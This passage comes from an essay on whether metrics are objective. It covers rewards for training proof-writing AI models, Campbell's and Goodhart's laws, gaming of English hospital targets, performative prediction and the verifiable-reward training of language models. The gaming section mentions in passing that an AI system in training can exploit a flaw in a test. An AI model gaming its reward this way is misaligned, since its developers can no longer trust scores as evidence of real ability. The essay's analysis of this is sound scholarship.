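- Total for Y = 50(1 + 0.8*k*) = 50 + 40*k*

X wins under the simple reward, where *k* is 0, but Y wins if *k* is above about 0.36. People who disagree about the purpose of mathematics could therefore disagree about which model is better, so the reward fails the check. The reward would pass for engineers who only need to know that a piece of flight software meets its specification. They have no use for an elegant proof, so they would all set *k* at 0.

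The third rule calls for consultation, and mathematicians have already argued much of this in public. By 16 September 2026, more than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' declaration. Tao, who helped write it, also published Gowers's reasons for not signing on his own blog. This meets Longino's condition about places for criticism very well. Her conditions about response and equal authority are harder to meet, because the companies choose the rewards. Calegari advises mathematicians to put their effort into hiring, publishing and teaching, which they control much more than they control "trillion-dollar companies".

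Consultation might not change the reward. Expert ratings are slow, expensive and open to dispute, so a developer could reasonably keep the simple rule for training and agree to other standards for what it publishes, such as a readable explanation and proper credit. The developer would then treat the checker's result as evidence that a proof is valid and let people judge its other merits.

A developer who followed Alexandrova's rules would also need to record the answers. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what a system is meant to optimise, why its designers chose that goal and how they measure it, and who has a stake in the result. This covers most of the first rule and helps with the third, because people need to know about a choice before they can object to it. But a developer could fill in such a report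 honestly without testing an alternative reward or giving anyone else a say.

Reward Reports add a schedule, which Alexandrova's rules lack. Gilbert and colleagues want developers to keep updating the document after release, because a system can change the conditions that made its reward sensible. For a proof-writing model, the assumption to watch would have been that solving a problem brings understanding. That assumption was safe when only people solved hard problems, but a developer who had written it down would have had a reason to revisit it by September 2026.

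## How metrics change what they measure

Gilbert and colleagues' advice to keep revising a reward report applies to metrics in general, because using a metric can change the conditions that made it a good one. In the Soviet Union, the total weight of a factory's products was once a useful measure of its output. When the government began to judge factories by weight, a nail factory did best by making only its largest nails, and when the government judged by number, it did best by making only its smallest. Either way, the country got too many nails of some sizes and too few of others.

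### Campbell's law

The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the nail factories in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the source of Campbell's law. Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called these two laws. An indicator is corrupt when the recorded number stops matching the facts, and a process is distorted when people change how they work for the sake of the number. Either effect can occur without the other, so a nail factory could report the weight of its output correctly and still make the wrong nails.

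Some American cities judged their police departments by clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the crime. This made the rate misleading but could leave police work much the same.

Another response distorted justice by letting burglars caught in the act get lighter sentences if they confessed to earlier unsolved burglaries. Each additional confession could shorten the sentence further. If a town had 100 burglaries and the police had solved 20, one prisoner who confessed to 30 more would raise the clearance rate from 20% to 50%. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell used, believed that many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they hadn't committed.

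Private contractors in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, were paid to teach children who had fallen behind at school. The payment depended on how much each pupil's test score improved. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test, so they had done what they promised.

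The contractors' defence works only if the score was all anyone wanted. Most people thought the episode scandalous, presumably because they wanted the children to learn and had accepted the score as a sign that they had. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not when the score became the aim. He noted that people still disagreed about a milder practice, coaching pupils on similar questions from other tests.

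Making a metric more rigorous doesn't necessarily protect it from distortion. Early in the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese officers gave huge estimates of enemy casualties that nobody could check. The American military replaced them with the "body count", a stricter measure that was easier to verify because it included only bodies left on the battlefield. But commanders then used it to judge individual units, which gave soldiers a reason to produce bodies. Campbell blamed the massacre of villagers at My Lai on the "worship of a quantitative indicator", which is close to what the historian Jerry Muller calls metric fixation. Campbell probably overstated the metric's role, since most units under the same pressure did nothing comparable.

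Campbell took these cases seriously but called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal". Anecdotes can show that corruption happens, but not how often, because people rarely tell stories about indicators that work. He also named two indicators that seemed relatively immune to corruption, the American census and the cost-of-living index. The census fits his law well, because politicians had made little use of it until shortly before he wrote. The index is harder to reconcile with the law, because he listed it among the indicators that regularly influenced political decisions.

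One plausible explanation is that a shop gains nothing when its prices push the index up, whereas police departments kept the records that others used to judge them. If so, the danger depends on whether people can alter the number they are judged by, as well as on how much is at stake.

### Goodhart's law, reactivity and performativity

Several other ideas overlap with Campbell's law, and writers often treat them as the same thing. The table applies each to a school exam.

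| Idea | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell's law | Using an indicator for decisions tends to corrupt it and distort the activity it monitors | Teachers whose pay depends on scores leak questions and drop music lessons |
| Goodhart's law | A statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it for control | High scorers used to do well at university, but after years of drilling the score predicts much less |
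| Reactivity | People change their behaviour because someone is measuring them | Pupils revise because they have an exam |
| Performativity | A description, model or metric helps to bring about what it describes | A pupil whom a test labels weak goes into a slower class and learns less |

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated his law about monetary policy. British governments had tried unsuccessfully to control inflation by setting limits on the money supply. According to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), he concluded that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it for control. This happens because people act differently when they know that someone will use their data to control them.

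Reactivity is broader than either law and can be harmless or good. Pupils who revise for an exam are reacting to a measurement, and they may learn a lot. Performativity differs from Goodhart's law because it can strengthen a pattern instead of breaking it, as when the slow class makes the test's label more accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, also warns against treating the subject as Goodhart's law under a new name.

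### Law school rankings

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools reacted to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, and they discuss the work in an interview, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). They chose law schools partly because the rankings were still fairly new, so long-serving staff could compare their jobs before and after. They interviewed deans and the associate deans who gathered figures on admissions and graduates' careers, and their book on the subject also covers prospective students. Several schools praised the project but declined to be studied.

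Interviews like these are good evidence of how people understood their work, but weaker evidence of how much the rankings changed law schools, because the schools also faced other pressures.

Espeland and Sauder identified two main mechanisms, one of which is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Applicants use the rankings to choose a school, and their choices affect later rankings. If two schools are equally good and one ranks higher by luck, it may attract stronger students, and the next ranking will reflect a real difference. Sauder says a change of one place isn't meaningful, although a change of ten may be.

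The other mechanism is commensuration. The magazine used one formula for every law school, including those with a different mission, such as preparing students for public service. Deans could describe at length what was special about their schools, but the formula reduced all of it to one number. A school could improve and still fall in the rankings, because its place also depended on how other schools did.

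Many deans believed the rankings did not capture their school's quality but felt they had to act as if the rankings did, because students, donors and professors paid attention to them. Associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs over poor numbers. Hiring committees asked dean candidates how they would handle the rankings or the school's reputation. Sauder wonders whether newer deans question the rankings less, since many have never worked without them.

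By 2021 Espeland thought that an earlier account she co-wrote had understated how much numbers help to create what they measure. Before the rankings, hardly anyone could have said which law school was 37th best in the country. The rankings made that a position deans could win or defend, or lose their jobs over.

### Models that come true

Economic models can also affect what they describe. Mennicken and Espeland (2019), in *What's New with Numbers?*, cite research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on how the use of financial models can make them more or less true. MacKenzie has distinguished four types of performativity:

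- *generic*: people in a market use the model
- *effective*: their use of it makes a difference to the market
- *Barnesian*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: their use of it makes the market more like the model
- *counterperformativity*: their use of it makes the market less like the model

MacKenzie's main example is a 1973 formula for pricing options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. At first, prices on the new options exchange in Chicago differed considerably from the formula's. Traders then used the formula to look for options that were too cheap or too expensive, and their trades moved prices towards it. The formula fit prices less well after the stock market crash of 1987. MacKenzie suggests that trading strategies based on the same theory may have contributed to the crash, which would make this a case of counterperformativity.

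Counterperformativity tends to be easy to notice because the prediction fails. If a forecast predicts a jam on a bridge, enough drivers may avoid the bridge that no jam forms. Barnesian performativity, in which using a prediction helps make it true, is harder to notice because the prediction turns out to be right.

### A prediction that confirms itself

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical account of predictions that change the outcomes they predict. In one example, a bank charges higher interest to people it considers likely to default on a loan, and the higher payments make them more likely to default.

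Suppose the bank predicts that a proportion *p* of a group of borrowers will default, and sets their interest rate accordingly. The true default rate is then

true rate = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

A predicted default rate *p* confirms itself if the true rate, 0.3 + 0.4*p*, also equals *p*. Setting *p* = 0.3 + 0.4*p* gives 0.6*p* = 0.3, so *p* = 0.5, which means that half the group will default if the bank predicts that rate.

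The bank can reach this prediction without knowing the formula. It only needs to replace each prediction with the default rate it last observed.

| Round | Prediction | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 42.0% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 48.7% |
| 4 | 48.7% | 49.5% |

The borrowers were changing along with the model, but to the bank it looks as if the model started out too optimistic and was corrected by retraining. The gap closes because each extra percentage point in the prediction adds only 0.4 points to defaults. If each added more than one point, the gap would grow with every round. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best available for the conditions it creates. They prove that retraining leads to such a model when the population doesn't react too strongly and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

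Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a metric changed what it measures. Suppose half of a second bank's borrowers would default whatever interest they paid. Its records would match the first bank's, with predicted and actual default rates of 50%. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to change the prediction, for instance by offering a lower interest rate to some borrowers chosen at random. If the first bank set interest as though only 10% would default, 34% would. That prediction would be badly wrong, but 16 fewer borrowers in every hundred would default than under the accurate one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a more general result. It describes how to find predictors that shape the data but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning roughly that no practical test on the data could tell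 them apart.

A predictor can even reduce its error by making people more predictable. In a riskier group whose true default rate is 0.6 + 0.2*p*, the self-confirming prediction is 75%. A common measure of error is the average squared difference between the prediction and each borrower's result, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. At a prediction of 75%, this error is 0.1875. If the bank raises the prediction to 83%, about 77% of the group default. The prediction is now too high, but the error falls to about 0.183 because the group's results are less mixed. Perdomo and colleagues show the same effect with a biased coin.

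A bank that cared only about reducing its model's error would thus have a reason to push more people into default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish *learning*, which finds patterns in a population, from *steering*, which moves the population. How far a predictor can steer depends on its power. A small lender in a big city can't steer borrowers much, since those who dislike its interest rate can go elsewhere, but a platform that most people use can steer them much more.

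### Waiting times in English hospitals

English health policy provides some of the best evidence on how often these effects occur and how much harm they do. From 2001, the government gave each health service organisation a public star rating based on about 50 kinds of performance target. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public shame and dismissal. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, so researchers could compare them with England.

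Reported performance improved dramatically, as Bevan and Hood acknowledge, but they also found reasons to distrust the figures.

| Requirement | Reported improvement | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department visits under 4 hours | The share of patients staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in April–June 2004 | In 2004–05, official figures said 96% met the limit, but a patient survey said 77% |
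| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000, but by the end of 2002–03 the worst managed nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" response times to below 8 minutes |
| Planned admissions within 12 months | By March 2003 almost nobody in England waited longer, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland | Auditors who checked 41 hospital trusts found deliberate misreporting at three |

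If ambulance response times were recorded accurately, a graph of them would decline fairly smoothly from just before eight minutes to just after. At the services suspected of misreporting, the graph had a spike at eight minutes and then a sudden drop, which suggests that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as taking eight minutes or less.

Hospitals also changed what they did. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring emergency waits. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the emergency department was confident it could see them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from responding to other emergencies. Another rule required hospitals to move patients from trolleys to beds within 12 hours, and some complied by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

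In the worst case, a large hospital met its waiting-time limit for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the limit didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was real. They concede that their evidence is patchy, because nobody audited the figures systematically and cases of gaming were discovered mostly by chance.

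Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined the four-hour limit more systematically, using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They looked for gaming and for *effort substitution*, in which staff neglect work that nobody measures. They found that waiting times fell sharply between 2003 and 2006, and found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects critics had predicted.

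This is good reason to doubt that gaming explains most of the fall in emergency waits. But it doesn't show that the whole system was harmless, since it concerns only one requirement and a different one harmed the eye patients. Hospital data might also miss some forms of gaming, such as keeping a patient in an ambulance before the clock starts.

Later evidence suggests that the four-hour limit both distorted care and saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used hospital records from April 2011 to March 2013. By then, a hospital that missed the overall standard in a given week was fined about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, more than twice the average payment for treating one. Every hospital faced the rule, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They looked at how many patients left after each length of stay, found a large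 spike at four hours, and estimated what the curve would have looked like without the limit.

The limit on waits cut them by an estimated 19 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital. The extra patients used so little hospital care that many seem to have been admitted just to meet the limit. These admissions helped raise the government's payments for inpatients by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. A year later the reduction was 3%, which is still large.

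Gruber and colleagues think that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. The limit shortened waits by different amounts depending on how severe patients' conditions were, but raised their chances of admission about equally. As crowding in the wards varied, the effect on admissions varied too, but the effect on waits hardly did. The effect on deaths varied with severity but not with crowding. These findings assume that the patients whom doctors hurried through before four hours were otherwise similar to the rest. The researchers found no difference in the characteristics on record, but doctors may notice things that records leave out.

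A spike at a limit can therefore have different causes. Inspectors found that staff had altered ambulance times, but in emergency departments at least some of the spike came from treating people sooner. Propper, Sutton and colleagues suggest in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance needs to improve, and few people in England defended long waits.

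Reducing gaming can conflict with openness. Publishing a metric's weights and cut-offs lets people object to the values in them, but it also shows managers what to game. Bevan and Hood suggest better audits, random visits, and keeping some details of the measurement uncertain in advance and publishing them later. They compare this uncertainty to a lottery, whose rules can be entirely public although nobody knows the winning numbers beforehand. Hospitals could object to the undisclosed details, but only after officials had used them to judge the hospitals.

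### Gaming and value judgments

Neutral metrics can be gamed, although people sometimes treat gaming as proof that metrics are not neutral. A child who wants to miss school can hold a thermometer against a lamp until it shows 39°C, but this doesn't put a value judgment into the thermometer. An AI system in training can likewise exploit a flaw in a neutral test. A metric can also involve values and be hard to game. The cost-of-living index rests on a view about what is good for consumers, yet Campbell thought it relatively safe from corruption.

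Gaming mainly damages objectivity in the factual sense. The child's parents will agree on 39°C and will have read the thermometer correctly, but they will be wrong about the child. In Texarkana, any examiner could have marked the tests by the same key and reached the same scores, but the scores no longer showed what the pupils had learned.

The cases do show that a value judgment in a metric can become part of how people work. The four-hour limit treated a stay of four hours and one minute as a failure, and a stay of eight hours as no worse. Gruber and colleagues quote a medical student who said that managers began to appear as a patient's stay approached three and a half hours, even if the patient was having a heart attack. The limit was based on the judgment that long waits were bad enough to justify overriding some of the doctors' priorities. If the estimate of lives saved is right, patients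 were better off because hospitals acted on that judgment.

Hospitals can also end up acting on a value that nobody chose. Because the limit covered only first appointments, one hospital arranged its clinics to favour new patients over existing ones, though probably no one in government thought a new patient's eyesight mattered more.

Nagel's distinction between estimating and appraising is harder to maintain in practice when people change their behavior to improve a metric. A journalist can report that a law school ranks 20th by a magazine's formula for quality without endorsing the formula. But suppose a dean tries to raise the school to 18th by moving money from a legal aid clinic to scholarships for applicants with high test scores. She has acted on the formula, whatever she privately thinks of it.

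Her success would also make the formula look better supported. After strong applicants have spent years choosing highly ranked schools, anyone who compares the rankings with the ability of each school's students will find a close match. The rankings helped to cause that match, so it is poor evidence that the magazine chose the right things to count.

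## Why numbers are trusted more than judges

The law school deans who followed rankings they distrusted could hardly expect applicants and donors to take their word for how good their schools were. The historian Theodore Porter made this kind of weakness central to his explanation, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), of why numbers have so much authority in public life. Porter thinks that officials and experts mostly adopt quantitative rules when other people distrust their judgment and they lack the standing to insist on it. He offers this in place of the common answer that other fields copied physics because it was so successful.

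### Rules as a response to distrust

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, uses income tax to explain the appeal of rules. A government could ask citizens to contribute their fair share, but many would plead hardship or point to the good they already do. It could also let expert officials decide what each person owes. Porter thinks these officials might do better than the tax code, but their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. A long tax code is clumsy, and accountants make a living from its loopholes, but hardly anyone can imagine replacing it with an official's discretion.

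In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants similarly argued that the figures in a company's accounts often mislead people unless an expert interprets them, so regulators should leave room for professional judgment. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts without standard categories. The accountants largely gave in, and set up their own standards board so that the government wouldn't dictate everything to them. Porter calls the influence of such professions "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", because people accept the professionals' numbers only on the assumption that the professionals had no freedom to choose them.

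Professions with more standing have kept their discretion. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, describes how accountants and actuaries in Victorian England fended off standard accounting rules for insurance firms, even after serious scandals. They asked the public to rely on their skill and argued that too much openness would cause needless alarm. High-energy physicists, who have as much prestige as any scientists, also depend heavily on knowing personally whose work to trust.

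Porter's explanation risks being circular. He suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest, then says that accountants' deference to routine shows they lack elite status. On that definition, no group bound by rules could be an elite, whatever the reason for the rules. The thesis needs separate evidence that a group came under pressure before it gave up its discretion, and Porter's best-known case provides some.

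### The Army Corps of Engineers

The US Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds flood defences, dams and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little need for standard methods, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The members of Congress who oversaw it wanted projects for their own districts and rarely examined its calculations closely.

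The Flood Control Act of 1936 required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorize it. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter's description of the act as a heroic effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". The act changed little at first, but spending on water projects and opposition to them both grew enormously in those years.

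Electricity companies saw public dams as unfair competition, and railways felt the same about canals. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings that had previously been friendly to the Army Corps of Engineers. They asked how the Corps had estimated the freight on a future waterway, what interest rate it had assumed, and whether it had allowed for daily variation in electricity use. They rarely won, but the Corps could no longer simply appeal to its experience.

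Other government agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the western states, and both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the project was to go to the Corps if the benefits were mainly flood control and to the Bureau if they were mainly irrigation. But a reservoir that holds back the spring melt both prevents floods and stores water for summer crops, and the two agencies used different methods to value these benefits and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade.

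The agencies concluded that they needed a single method and increasingly recruited academic economists to apply it. Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997) quotes Porter's view that cost-benefit analysis became a universal standard because of "bureaucratic conflict in a context of overwhelming public distrust". The hostile questions came before the detailed rules, which supports his view.

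Both agencies already had their own methods when they disagreed about the Kings River, so having a method was not enough to produce agreement. A shared method can produce it, but only because somebody has decided how to value flood control against irrigation. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2022) has since acknowledged that its use of benefit-cost analysis contributed to undervaluing the environmental and social benefits of water projects.

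The choice of discount rate still affects which projects get funded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2016), the executive branch judged projects using a 7% rate. A project that Congress had authorized could struggle to get construction money if its benefits looked too small at that rate.

### Scientists who distrusted themselves

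Porter's engineers gave up discretion because outsiders distrusted them, but the scientists whom the historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison describe in *Objectivity* (2007) came to distrust themselves. Daston and Galison studied scientific atlases, the books of pictures that teach researchers what a skeleton or a snowflake looks like. In the eighteenth century, a good illustrator was supposed to correct the flaws of the individual specimen and draw the ideal type. By the later nineteenth century, many scientists thought these corrections let people draw what they hoped to see.

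The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes that falling drops make. His published drawings were symmetrical. When he photographed splashes in the 1890s, he saw that they were irregular and realised that he had been treating the irregular ones as accidents. Daston and Galison treat his change of mind as a turn to mechanical objectivity, because he now let the camera record each splash without correcting it.

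The statistician Karl Pearson made self-restraint a general rule. Porter quotes his view that a scientist should strive for "self-elimination in his judgments". But when Worthington photographed splashes, the camera removed his influence only on how the splash looked in the picture. He still chose the subject and when to release the flash, much as a metric's designer still decides what to count.

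### Metric fixation

Jerry Muller thinks many organizations have taken the preference for rules much too far. strategy+business' *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation* summarises the three beliefs behind what he calls metric fixation:

1. Numerical indicators are better than judgment that comes from experience and talent.
2. Making the numbers public makes an organization accountable.
3. The best way to motivate people is to reward them for their measured performance.

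Muller defines metric fixation as the persistence of these beliefs "despite their unintended negative consequences". The third belief most directly invites the corruption that Campbell's law describes.

Someone can hold all three beliefs without thinking that metrics are free of value judgment. A sales manager could hold them and still know that she pays her staff by revenue because she cares about revenue. But the first belief is easier to hold if one thinks that only people have values, because replacing a person with a number then seems to have no downside.

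Muller's definition also makes metric fixation hard to identify in advance, because the definition requires the metric to do harm. England's four-hour limit on emergency waits reflected all three beliefs but still seems to have saved lives. Muller would not necessarily object to the limit. He told Inside Higher Ed that his critique "is not of measurement as such", and that he isn't against publishing information or rewarding achievement.

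### How a number changes a choice

Psychologists have found a simpler reason why numbers influence people so much. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 preregistered experiments, whose plans were recorded before the data were collected. Eight are in the main paper, with 9,303 participants, and 13 are in a supplement, with 13,936. Typically, participants chose between two options, each better in one respect, and the researchers varied which feature was shown as a number.

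In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. Everyone knew that prices on the site ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five stars. Half the participants saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of star symbols. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, each worth $100.

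When the price was a number, 33.0% chose Hotel Luxe. When the rating was a number, 51.6% did. The researchers report the effect size as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √0.516 − 2 arcsin √0.330 ≈ 0.379

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The difference between one cash symbol and four may feel smaller than the difference between $100 and $400, so this experiment alone doesn't prove much about numbers. Another experiment used words and gave participants a key to their exact meanings ("almost certain", for example, meant 95%). Participants had to promote one of two software engineers, one more likely to advance through the ranks and the other more likely to stay with the company.

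| What participants saw as a number | Share who promoted the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Neither likelihood | 32.7% |
| Both likelihoods | 27.9% |
| Only the likelihood of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the likelihood of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. When one feature was a number and the other was not, people's choices shifted towards whichever engineer did better on the number.

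Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation and attribute it partly to *comparison fluency*, or how easily people can use information to judge differences. It is easy to see that 95% is 15 points more than 80%, but comparing "almost certain" with "a very good chance" takes an extra step, even for people who have the key.

The researchers tested this explanation by rewriting simple scores as awkward fractions. Participants chose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. With scores of 75/100 and 25/100, 84.1% chose the more beneficial plan when benefit was shown as a number, and 75.0% chose it when efficiency was. When the same scores were written as 51/68 and 23/92, those shares were 72.7% and 78.4% respectively. The effect had disappeared, with a slight difference in the opposite direction.

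The effect can also cost people money. In another experiment, participants hired a worker and earned a bonus that depended on how well the worker did in a trivia game. They could see the worker's scores in two other games, one of which better predicted trivia performance. People who saw the less useful score as a number earned 6% less than people who saw the more useful one as a number.

These experiments show that people give numbers extra weight, but not that people believe numbers are neutral. Asked which feature of a restaurant mattered more, 72.4% of participants said cost when it was shown as a number and 76.4% when it wasn't, which is not a significant difference. The paper leaves open whether people also find numbers more trustworthy. A traveller might know that a booking site chose to show the price as a number and the rating as a graphic, and still lean towards the cheaper hotel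 because subtracting prices is easy.

Metrics could therefore dominate decisions even in an organization where nobody thinks they are neutral. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a patient choosing between cancer treatments may get a number for how long she can expect to live but only a description of her quality of life. Her doctor may not think that survival matters more, but presenting the two this way could push her towards the treatment that offers a longer life.

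### Formulas against experts

In many fields, human judges are no more accurate than rules, so trusting the numbers is not simply a mistake. Psychologists have compared *clinical* prediction, in which an expert weighs information about a person in her head, with *mechanical* prediction, in which an equation or other fixed rule combines the same information. The information might be a prisoner's age, previous convictions and conduct in prison.

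*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour that compared predictions made by human judgment (clinical) with those made by formal rules or statistics (mechanical). Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, while clinical predictions were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The advantage of mechanical prediction held across different kinds of task and judge, including experienced judges.

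Experts often did as well as the formula, which weakens the case against them. But a formula that only matches an expert is still attractive if it costs less to run. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, even though one might expect their insight to help most there.

The mechanical method can still use human judgment as an input. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl's review of 136 studies, lists interviewers' ratings among the data that a formula might combine. People seem to be good at collecting information and worse at combining it. A hospital could ask a nurse to rate how confused a patient seems, then use an equation to weight her rating.

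To compare formulas with human judges, researchers need an outcome to score both against. Suppose a formula is better than a parole board at predicting which released prisoners the police will arrest again. If the board was trying to predict arrests, it should probably use the formula. But the board may also have been considering whether a prisoner had served long enough for what he did, or whether he could care for a dying parent. Its decisions would then predict arrests less accurately, but that wouldn't make them worse decisions.

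### The value of consistency

Formulas do well partly because they give the same answer to the same case every time, which experts often don't. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge gave 50 American federal judges identical files on a set of convicted defendants. In an extortion case, one judge would have imposed 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and another three years and no fine. The pathologists who disagreed about tumours in the same rat livers are a less dramatic example.

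The hotel experiment suggests that people can also be inconsistent with themselves. Many participants would evidently have picked a different hotel depending on whether the rating appeared as "5.0" or as five stars. A rule that gave price and rating fixed weights would pick the same hotel in both cases.

Inconsistency adds to error even when a judge is right on average. Suppose an admissions tutor predicts students' exam marks. She is 3 marks too generous on average, and her predictions also vary by about 4 marks (their standard deviation) depending on her mood and what she read last. If the two sources of error are independent, and we ignore whatever nobody could have predicted, her average squared error is

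3² + 4² = 25

A perfectly consistent formula that was 3 marks too generous, as she is, would have an average squared error of 9. One that was 4 marks too generous would have an error of 16, still lower than hers. So a rule can be more biased than a person and still be more accurate.

But a consistent rule also repeats any mistake built into it. If ten tutors have different biases, a student whom one of them underrates may do better with another. If all ten use one formula that underrates students from small schools, all ten will underrate those students. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost repeated its mistake wherever health systems relied on it.

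Consistency can also matter for its own sake. In an interview with Triple Canopy, Porter considers a welfare system in which a few officials decide who gets help by their own sense of need. He thinks they may respond to the suffering of people near them, and that the system is especially bad for anyone seen as different. He says a rule that applies regardless of who is asking "enforces a kind of equality". He also thinks professionals can temper rules with discretion, since nobody who writes a rule foresees every case.

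This is a strong moral argument for rules. A claimant with an unusual illness may do better with a sympathetic official than with a fixed test, but a claimant whom the official dislikes will do better with the test. A government that chooses the test has judged that protecting claimants from an official's dislike is worth failing some who have unusual illnesses.

### Taking pensions out of yearly politics

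A rule can replace repeated political decisions. For example, Congress voted to raise American social security benefits by 15% in 1970, 10% in 1971 and 20% in September 1972, two months before a presidential election. Automatic increases tied to consumer prices, which began in 1975, ended the need for such votes.

Once pensions were tied to prices by rule, people argued about which price index to use. In 2013, President Obama proposed switching to one that accounts for shoppers replacing expensive goods with cheaper ones. It usually rises about 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly, which would make a pension about 6% smaller after 20 years. Some advocates for pensioners wanted an index that gives more weight to medical care, to reflect what older people buy, but Congress adopted neither index.

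Studies of what older people buy can help show which index best tracks their cost of living, but not whether pensions should follow the cost of living at all. Suppose a pension starts at 40% of the average wage, and wages rise 1.5% a year faster than prices. If the pension follows prices, it will buy as much after 20 years as it did at the start, but be worth only about 30% of the average wage. If it follows wages, pensioners will share in the country's growth, and workers will pay more for pensions.

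A formula would link pensions to either prices or wages more consistently than a committee that met every year, so pensioners would have good reason to prefer a formula. But it would be just as consistent whichever one was used, so its consistency is no reason to choose prices over wages. Nor does that consistency give the statisticians who calculate the index any special authority to make the choice.

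## Why outcome-based AI training is called objective

Developers of language models have moved much of their training from human ratings to automatic checks, which many of them call objective. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes the change in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025). He writes that in the standard recipe at the start of 2025, a model first learned from a huge body of text, then imitated example answers, and then went through a fairly short stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). During that year, laboratories added a much longer stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's answers to maths and coding problems.

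### What researchers mean by the word

Karpathy thinks developers can run RLVR for longer because it uses "objective (non-gameable) reward functions". The word in brackets suggests he means that a model can't earn the reward without solving the problem, which is a claim about accuracy. He doesn't discuss whether choosing the problems involves values.

*BV-Blend* (Chang, Wu and Chang, 2026) contrasts the "objective" signals of correctness in maths and code with "more subjective tasks". A program can compare a model's answer with a known one, so developers depend less on people's preferences and on AI judges, which may be biased or easy to exploit. "Objective" here means that the result doesn't depend on the rater and that the standard of correctness is clear, not that the signals are free of value judgments.

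The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on. One is "objective truth", which he defines as everyone agreeing on what good solutions are, so "objective" here means agreed upon. He separately lists the property that the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, so he evidently doesn't assume that agreement guarantees accuracy. People can also agree because they share a value. For example, if everyone thinks a faster delivery route is better, the task of finding one has "objective truth" in Wei's sense.

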